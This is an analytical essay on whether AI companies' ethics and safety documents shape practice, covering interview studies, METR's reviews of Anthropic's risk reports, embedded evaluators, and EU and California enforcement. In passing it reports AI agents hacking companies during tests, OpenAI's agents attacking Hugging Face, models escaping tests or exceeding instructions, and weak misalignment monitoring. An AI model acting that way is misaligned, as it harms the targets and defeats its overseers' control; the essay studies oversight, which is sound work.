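In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues used institutional theory to study people whose job was to build ethics into AI products. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Colleagues were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff seldom had the authority to require a change. Launch schedules, metrics and reorganisations also hindered their work.

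Product managers controlled time and money, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when little time was left to fix anything. Ethics staff who joined a project at the design stage had better experiences because they could still change its direction.

Companies judged employees by figures such as revenue and monthly users, and harm is much harder to count. One intern had to look for proof that ignoring a harm would cost the company more money than limiting how people used its platform, but never saw any concrete enough. Engineers who tried tools for testing fairness asked what score they needed, 80% or 85%, but often there was no clear answer.

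Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships on which the ethics staff relied. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

No procedure stopped a harmful product, so someone had to object personally, which could damage their career. One man who had started his company's ethics initiatives left because he expected that, if a problem emerged near a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower and would have no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, first author of *Datasheets for Datasets*, whose departure from Google was widely reported.

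A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because fairness problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six replies are far too few to generalise from, but an assessor could easily run a similar test by asking people outside the safety team whether they have ever dealt with it.

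This looks more like improvisation than deception. Ali and colleagues consider "ethics washing" too simple a description, because some interventions succeeded when the ethics staff found the right allies. Such a company could publish an accurate account of its best project and still mislead readers about the others.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked 26 people who had recently worked on AI ethics at US technology companies how well they had established new practices and whether those practices had changed any products. The interviewees had often succeeded in establishing practices, including release procedures, documentation and reusable tools, but these were still significantly decoupled from product decisions. Ethics staff did not control the products, depended on support from leaders, and struggled to make a case about harms that had not happened yet.

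They had more success when they could present a concern as one of legal compliance or product quality. The title refers to the narrow kind of ethics that resulted, which has little to offer on questions outside those two categories. If this holds for datasheets, a company might change a dataset in response to a question about consent, because consent has legal consequences, but change nothing in response to the question of which tasks to rule out. To find out how far a company's engagement goes, an assessor should therefore pick a question that no law or customer has forced on it.

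David Horneber's 2025 review of research on responsible AI found both policy-practice and means-ends decoupling. An AI company that follows its own procedures may therefore still have means-ends decoupling.

People who share a purpose can interpret a principle very differently, as Do-Ngoc and Carmel found in their interviews about AI systems for combating human trafficking. One interviewee's organisation built a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation. It has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, and resets after two hours of inactivity, because an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. Another interviewee, who works with dark-web intelligence, regarded personal data as clues and thought privacy should give way when people were being exploited, but both interviewees could sincerely sign a policy that promised to protect victims.

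Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore dispute that there is a single gap between principles and practice. Even a concern that shapes a finished system can be lost later. One interviewee described tools that lapsed after the staff responsible for them left, which sincerity at the outset would not have prevented.

### From technology companies to frontier developers

These interviews give a poor estimate of how common decoupling is at frontier developers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to discuss them. Interviewees also had to judge their own influence, which is hard, and the researchers could not check the accounts against company records.

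The subject matter also differs, since the interviewees worked largely on fairness and similar questions, while frontier safety frameworks concern catastrophic risks. A chief executive may listen more to a team that warns about biological weapons than to one that warns about biased advertisements. Frameworks also set thresholds in advance, which partly answers the engineers who asked what score they needed, although Anthropic found some of its own thresholds too ambiguous to apply.

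Other conditions probably carry over. Google and Meta are large technology companies as well as AI developers. Frontier developers also compete to release models quickly, so pressure from launch dates may be at least as strong. Datasheets include questions about consent, bias and labour, concerns of the sort that the interviewees struggled to get onto the agenda. The studies therefore give some reason to raise the starting odds that a developer's data documentation is ceremonial, but much less reason to raise them for its frontier safety framework.

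### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the nonprofit that compared frontier safety policies, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and revised its own report several times during the review. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

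The reviews have been critical. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and vague questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but its own tests and other evidence had since made the risk look low. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in response, and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes.

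Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a long section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section argues from eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped detection. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

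A developer can be right about its current model for a reason that will not apply to the next one. If its models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance weakens as they improve. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case also started from a belief that seemed well supported at the time.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Information asymmetry is usually hard to observe, but here outsiders compared both versions.

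Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. Staff had also recorded the failures in an internal report. If the documentation were ceremonial, the company would probably have had little beyond the public text. The fuller internal version therefore fits secrecy or security better than ceremony, though it doesn't prove that anyone acted on the examples.

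Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. After receiving Anthropic's feedback, METR clarified some wording and improved part of the methodology but did not change any conclusions. A company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to use its veto, although news of the veto might have looked worse than the review if it had leaked.

The public report is also less flattering than it had to be. Its topics, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), include direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Like the admissions in Anthropic's system cards, these disclosures would be odd in a document written purely to reassure.

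METR had much more access for two assessments published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, so an assessor should check whether the answer depends on which version applies.

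Readers have to take more on trust in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, which is more than a company's own redacted report usually reveals. They still can't check METR's reasoning.

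### The terms for embedded evaluators

Frontier developers have recently gone further and let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help malicious actors or competitors. It compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. A Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026) gives many of the terms. OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

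| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
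| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |

METR can also say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

Such terms need checking against each assessment. METR states that, for its November assessments, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the narrow categories Anthropic announced in October. METR may have done that work under an earlier agreement, but if later assessments include the same statement, Anthropic's practice will not match its announcement.

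These arrangements count against the prediction that decoupled organisations avoid inspection. Anthropic invited back METR, an evaluator that had criticised it. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, and by October it had an office at the company and the right to publish without a veto. OpenAI's terms are weaker evidence, because an agreed scope may exclude what the company least wants an assessor to see, and a delay can postpone a finding until after a release.

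Both companies also had strong reasons to appear open. Sizov notes that since late August, new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions had emerged every week or two. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. A developer with ceremonial safety practices might have made the same announcement under that pressure. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) grew out of a pilot assessment that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all joined months earlier, so the incidents of late summer can't be the whole explanation.

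### Whether the inspection is itself a ceremony

Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to turn inspection into a ceremony too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's inspection of Anthropic could not be a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the task, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

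Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and six people can examine only a small part of a large company's work. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to be independent and hold no equity in the company, but an evaluator that uses the company's laptops and offices still has something to lose by offending it.

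Close ties would be more worrying if METR's reports were consistently favourable. So far METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence, its monitoring and its handling of a threshold, but has agreed each time that the overall risk was low. An honest evaluator would produce this pattern if the risk really was low, but so would an evaluator that felt free to criticise the details and reluctant to reject the conclusion. If METR reported a high risk and Anthropic published no objection to METR's continued access, that would help to distinguish the two explanations.

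Inspection can also change a company's practice before the inspectors have found anything. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests before disclosing in July that its models had hacked three companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, staff found transcripts that the scan had missed, and that these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity.

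Staff had to collect the underlying records for someone who might read them, and in doing so they found a mistake in the company's disclosure. A purely ceremonial inspection would probably not have led them to it. The account comes from Anthropic, but the company had little to gain from inventing an error that made its first search look careless.

Inspectors' recommendations may not lead to changes. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. METR can't order Anthropic to change anything, and unlike the nuclear industry's safety body, it isn't backed by a regulator known to act on its findings. An assessor should look up METR's earlier recommendations, such as those on improving the staff survey, and check which appear in the next risk report.

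An inspection can also be thorough and still achieve little. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not make standard claims about risk that an evaluator could confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise emphasised evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Without better methods, embedded evaluators could do everything they promised and leave the public no safer, which would be means-ends decoupling.

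But detecting policy-practice decoupling takes much less science. An evaluator who can't tell whether a model is secretly misaligned can still check whether the company ran the monitoring it described, who read the alerts, and whether a warning ever delayed anything. The evaluator could learn much of this from timestamps and a few interviews.

METR's reviews also have little bearing on training data, because they concern catastrophic risk. They don't show whether anyone at Anthropic considers consent before adding a new source of text, and the company's candour about misalignment is weak evidence that anyone does. Someone with METR's level of access could pick twenty data sources at random and ask for the earliest written discussion of each. If the discussions all date from the week when the company prepared its public training summary, they came too late to affect which sources it used.

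## Rules, inspections and procedures that tie documents to practice

METR can criticise Anthropic's monitoring but can't make the company improve it. A government can force a developer to act, and a developer can adopt procedures that make its own documents harder to ignore. Which remedy is likely to work depends on why the documents became ceremonial. Inspection should help more with a company that only pretends to follow its procedures than with one whose staff follow procedures that achieve nothing. In the second case, stricter enforcement may only make staff follow them more carefully.

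Outsiders could also leave the documents as they are and hope that the company eventually keeps its promises, as the formerly Communist budgeting agency did. But that change took years of staff turnover, and a frontier developer can release several models in one year. Scrapping the documents would save staff time and avoid false reassurance, but critics could no longer hold a company to its written promises. Governments in Europe and California have instead made some of the documents compulsory.

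### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's duty to publish a training summary began on 2 August 2025, nine days after the European Commission issued the official template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's AI Office could enforce the duty only from 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments called the AI Omnibus have postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

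The law firm Slaughter and May points out that a developer must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. By then the developer has made all its decisions about data. The law therefore serves the datasheet's aim of informing readers, but does little to make developers think about the data before they choose it.

A second EU document, the Model Documentation Form, is mostly for regulators. It is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The form covers a model's design, data, computing power and energy use, and includes a field for how and why the developer made its main design choices in training. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both companies still have to keep equivalent documentation.

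California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU training summary | EU Model Documentation Form | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | Types, sizes and sources of training data, and how it handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content | Technical details of the model and the reasons for design choices | A frontier safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
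| Who can read it | Anyone | Regulators on request, and in part companies that build on the model | Anyone, though some risk assessments go only to the state |
| What else it must do | Keep the summary up to date | Keep the form up to date and store it for ten years | Follow its own framework and report critical safety incidents |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same, for breaching the underlying duty | $1 million per violation |

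The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks. But SB 53 ties a document to practice most directly, because a large developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law. The developer writes that framework itself, though, and a loosely worded one is easy to obey. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives companies a new reason to withdraw promises they might not keep. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it gave other reasons, and the timing doesn't show that the law played any part.

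The fines also differ. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

### What developers published before and after enforcement began

In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish training summaries began, Blankvoort and colleagues found none from any major provider. Some companies instead wrote a paragraph or two about data in their model cards. The policy group Open Future quoted the Gemini 3 Pro card in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* and objected that developers were not free to ignore the summary template. By March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing using the template, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (2026).

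Shortly before enforcement began, the blogger Maynard counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, including some from each of those three. The lab had found 80 by early December.

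The large developers seem to have published no summaries for at least five months after the duty began, and the number of summaries rose sharply around the date when the AI Office could start to punish developers. The threat of fines is the obvious explanation, although some summaries may have existed earlier without anyone noticing, since the researchers found the pages where Google, Anthropic and Mistral kept theirs only by chance. Developers that published nothing were not decoupling in the usual sense, because they had not produced even a ceremonial document.

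Compliance is still patchy. The lab's list of models that seem to need a summary but lack one grew from 20 in August to 46 in December. The share with a summary slipped from 39 of 59 (66%) to 80 of 126 (63%), although the lab may simply have looked at more models. Google's models account for 14 of the missing summaries, Anthropic's for six, and OpenAI's and IBM's for four each. IBM scored highest in the 2025 Transparency Index, so a missing summary is poor evidence that a company is secretive in general.

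The list is preliminary, and some gaps may be lawful. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab thinks this omission might be allowed if Sol is built on Luna. It gave the published summaries mostly middling or poor grades and concluded that most providers were "trying to box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published the training data form. If a company doesn't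 reply, the Commission can issue a further request and then fine it for failing to answer.

The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, including how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. An honest answer about the recommendations would reveal more about decoupling than another form would, because it would show whether anything changed.

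### The first disputes in California

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The group believed this level required special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered this a misreading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said a model needed the safeguards only if it could also work by itself for long periods.

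OpenAI may well have intended that reading from the start, but it clarified the wording only in the report it published with the model, after it had decided which safeguards to use. A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can do little if a company can decide at release what an ambiguous sentence means. A regulator could fix this by requiring developers to resolve such ambiguities before testing.

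SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed. The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over similar incidents, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

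OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In December, state attorney general Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill with stronger guardrails, including "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

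By then Bonta had also sued OpenAI. His office subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit followed in November and accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It includes a public nuisance claim, a kind of claim much older than SB 53.

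If the state wins, describing safeguards that don't exist will become riskier for every developer. Some will build the safeguards, but others may describe less, as the legal-risk explanation would predict.

### Whether legal pressure produces only symbols

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without spelling out what compliance involved. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which drew on a survey of 346 organisations, she argued that employers first respond to such laws by creating visible signs of compliance, such as an equal-opportunity office or a written policy. The law encouraged this because it was vague, it regulated procedures more than results, and the government enforced it weakly.

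In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues later examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to treat an anti-discrimination office or grievance procedure as a sign of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. This was especially likely when they would otherwise have had to rule on something they couldn't observe. Employers had in effect helped define what the law required of them.

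The same could happen with AI documents. The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and if every large developer gives the same vague answer about crawled websites, the AI Office may accept that as the normal level of detail. Martino Lena (2026) warns in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office already relies on definitions of safety and compliance that come partly from the developers. The EU summary also shares the law's emphasis on procedure, since a developer can fully comply and still keep every dataset.

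Enforcement is the main difference. The EU's fines are large, and the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that size can't check many claims about training data against the data itself.

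Research on employment also suggests that some compliance structures work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Where employers made particular people responsible for diversity, the share of women and minorities in management rose most broadly. Diversity training, though at least as visible, had little effect. This suggests that a law should require a responsible person with a measurable task rather than another statement of principle.

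### Whether policymakers want more than symbols

All this assumes that lawmakers want companies to take the documents seriously. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, argue that policymakers often expect only ceremonial adoption, and that problems arise when someone doesn't realize this.

One example is a development charity whose British head office introduced "beneficiary statistics" to reassure donors. The Asian office took the figures seriously. It gave up small experimental projects and advocacy, whose beneficiaries are hard to count, and repeated projects that raised the numbers, such as building toilets, with hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. The director for Asia said, "In the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure."

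There is some evidence that AI lawmakers would settle for symbolic measures. The AI Office accepted broad ranges for dataset sizes when Open Future had proposed exact figures. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying. Late amendments also narrowed the bill's protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

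A simpler explanation for such a compromise, however, is that lawmakers wanted a strong rule but lacked the votes. Officials' later actions are better evidence of what they wanted. The Commission pursued developers that had not published the form, Bonta sued, and Wiener publicly regretted a gap in his own law. Officials who wanted only a show of compliance would have had little reason to do any of this, at least until the hacking incidents made inaction embarrassing.

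Ramoglou and colleagues also limit their argument to practices that turn organisational life into numbers, and exclude those that express an ethical commitment. Their argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to a question about consent, but it does apply to scoring the answers. If regulators or customers came to rely on grades like those the AI Accountability Lab awards, developers might work on earning marks instead of choosing better data.

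### The case for sanctions and inspection

Legal pressure can still be useful. In January 2026 the EU already had a published template, a legal duty and plenty of critics, but no major developer seems to have published a summary until enforcement was months away. Even a vague summary gives a newspaper or a regulator a statement to question. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

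*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, makes a related case for California's SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, with government bodies then checking the claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The report also finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies. Without it, the state would rely more on companies' claims than on its own checks.

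Evidence from other industries suggests using penalties and inspections for different purposes. A fine suits a missing document, because anyone can see that it is missing. For promises, Short and Toffel's findings favour regular surveillance over explicit threats, so inspectors should spend most of their time on the work behind the document. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, which would give public officials access similar to what METR's embedded evaluators have by agreement.

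Stricter inspection is still subject to the trade-off Wijen describes, in which uniform rules improve compliance but can defeat their purpose. Inspectors can reduce this trade-off by asking which decisions a document affected, while leaving the developer free to choose how it made them.

### Procedures a developer can adopt

Developers can prevent late drafting without an inspector by requiring answers before anyone collects data. The invented language-learning company could block new recordings from its training storage until someone writes down what the speakers agreed to and a colleague approves the answer. This also preserves details that Winecoff and Bogen warn may be very hard to reconstruct later.

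Such an approval step becomes a ritual once teams learn which answers get approved. They copy the answer from the last project, and the colleague approves it without reading it. An assessor can ask how many answers the colleague has sent back. If the colleague has sent back none after two years and hundreds of datasets, they probably aren't reading the answers.

A developer can name a person with the power to stop a release, so that concerns reach someone who can act on them. The EU's Code of Practice requires something close to this for the riskiest models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money,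 information and computing power.

A company can fill all four roles on paper and still give nobody the power to stop anything. It might choose someone too junior, as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod, or someone whose bonus depends on the launch. The chief executive might also overrule the person informally, leaving no record. Requiring a written reason for every override to be sent to the board would make this harder. The best evidence that the power is real is that someone has used it and kept their job.

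A document can be accurate without affecting what a team does. A log of changed decisions addresses this problem by recording what the team had planned, which question or test result made it reconsider, what it did, and who decided. The log should cover safety tests as well as data. Martino Lena points out that developers choose what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, which would require each company to say what it chose but leave the choice to the company.

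Staff can fill a log with trivial changes, or credit the template with changes they had already planned. A target of ten changed decisions per quarter would make this almost certain, and would repeat the charity's mistake with its toilets. Recording the original plan before anyone reads the questions helps, as does including cases in which the team reconsidered and kept its plan. Lawyers may object to a written record of known problems. A company could show the log to inspectors in confidence instead of publishing it, though a court might still order the company to hand it over.

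Finally, outsiders can check a random sample of answers against the underlying records. This catches honest mistakes as well as false claims, and it stops the company from presenting only its best projects. The sample can be small if errors are common. If one answer in ten is wrong and the checker always recognises a wrong one, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With five answers it falls to 41%. If only one answer in fifty is wrong, 20 checks would find an error 33% of the time, so a clean sample doesn't prove that every answer is right.

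Sampling becomes ceremonial when the checker confirms only that an answer exists, or when the company knows in advance which answers the checker will choose. Sampling also depends on a checker who can report bad news without being penalized. Someone other than the company, such as a regulator, could draw the sample and publish the number of errors.

### Procedures that staff can revise

A developer could do all of this properly and still fail to reduce harm. Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, studied this problem at four multinationals: two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company. All four carried out their social responsibility policies and faced pressure mainly from regulators. But the policies mostly achieved their goals at the water utility and one mining company, and mostly failed at the other two.

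After 81 interviews with managers and a review of 70 reports, articles and web posts, the researchers attributed the difference to how the companies learned. The two successful companies investigated conditions in each place and adapted their practices to them. The other two collected information across the company to make practices the same everywhere. The successful companies had also involved more of their staff, and saw social responsibility more as a business opportunity than as a defence.

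Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers judged success partly by the opinions of managers and local people. Companies with better results may also have found it easier to experiment. But the idea fits datasheets well, since their designers wanted teams to adapt the questions to their field. The language-learning company might discover that most learners tap "agree" without reading. A company focused on consistency would show the same consent screen in every app, while an experimental one would try several screens, ask learners afterwards what they thought they had agreed to, and replace any screens they had misunderstood.

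Athanasopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders find experiments harder to evaluate than uniform procedures. An inspector who sees five different consent screens may suspect disorder, and a company that wants to please the inspector will go back to one. They also think consistency may help limit a company's worst effects. A developer could therefore keep a fixed minimum standard for every dataset, such as never using recordings without permission, and let teams change the rest as long as they record what they tried and how it turned out.
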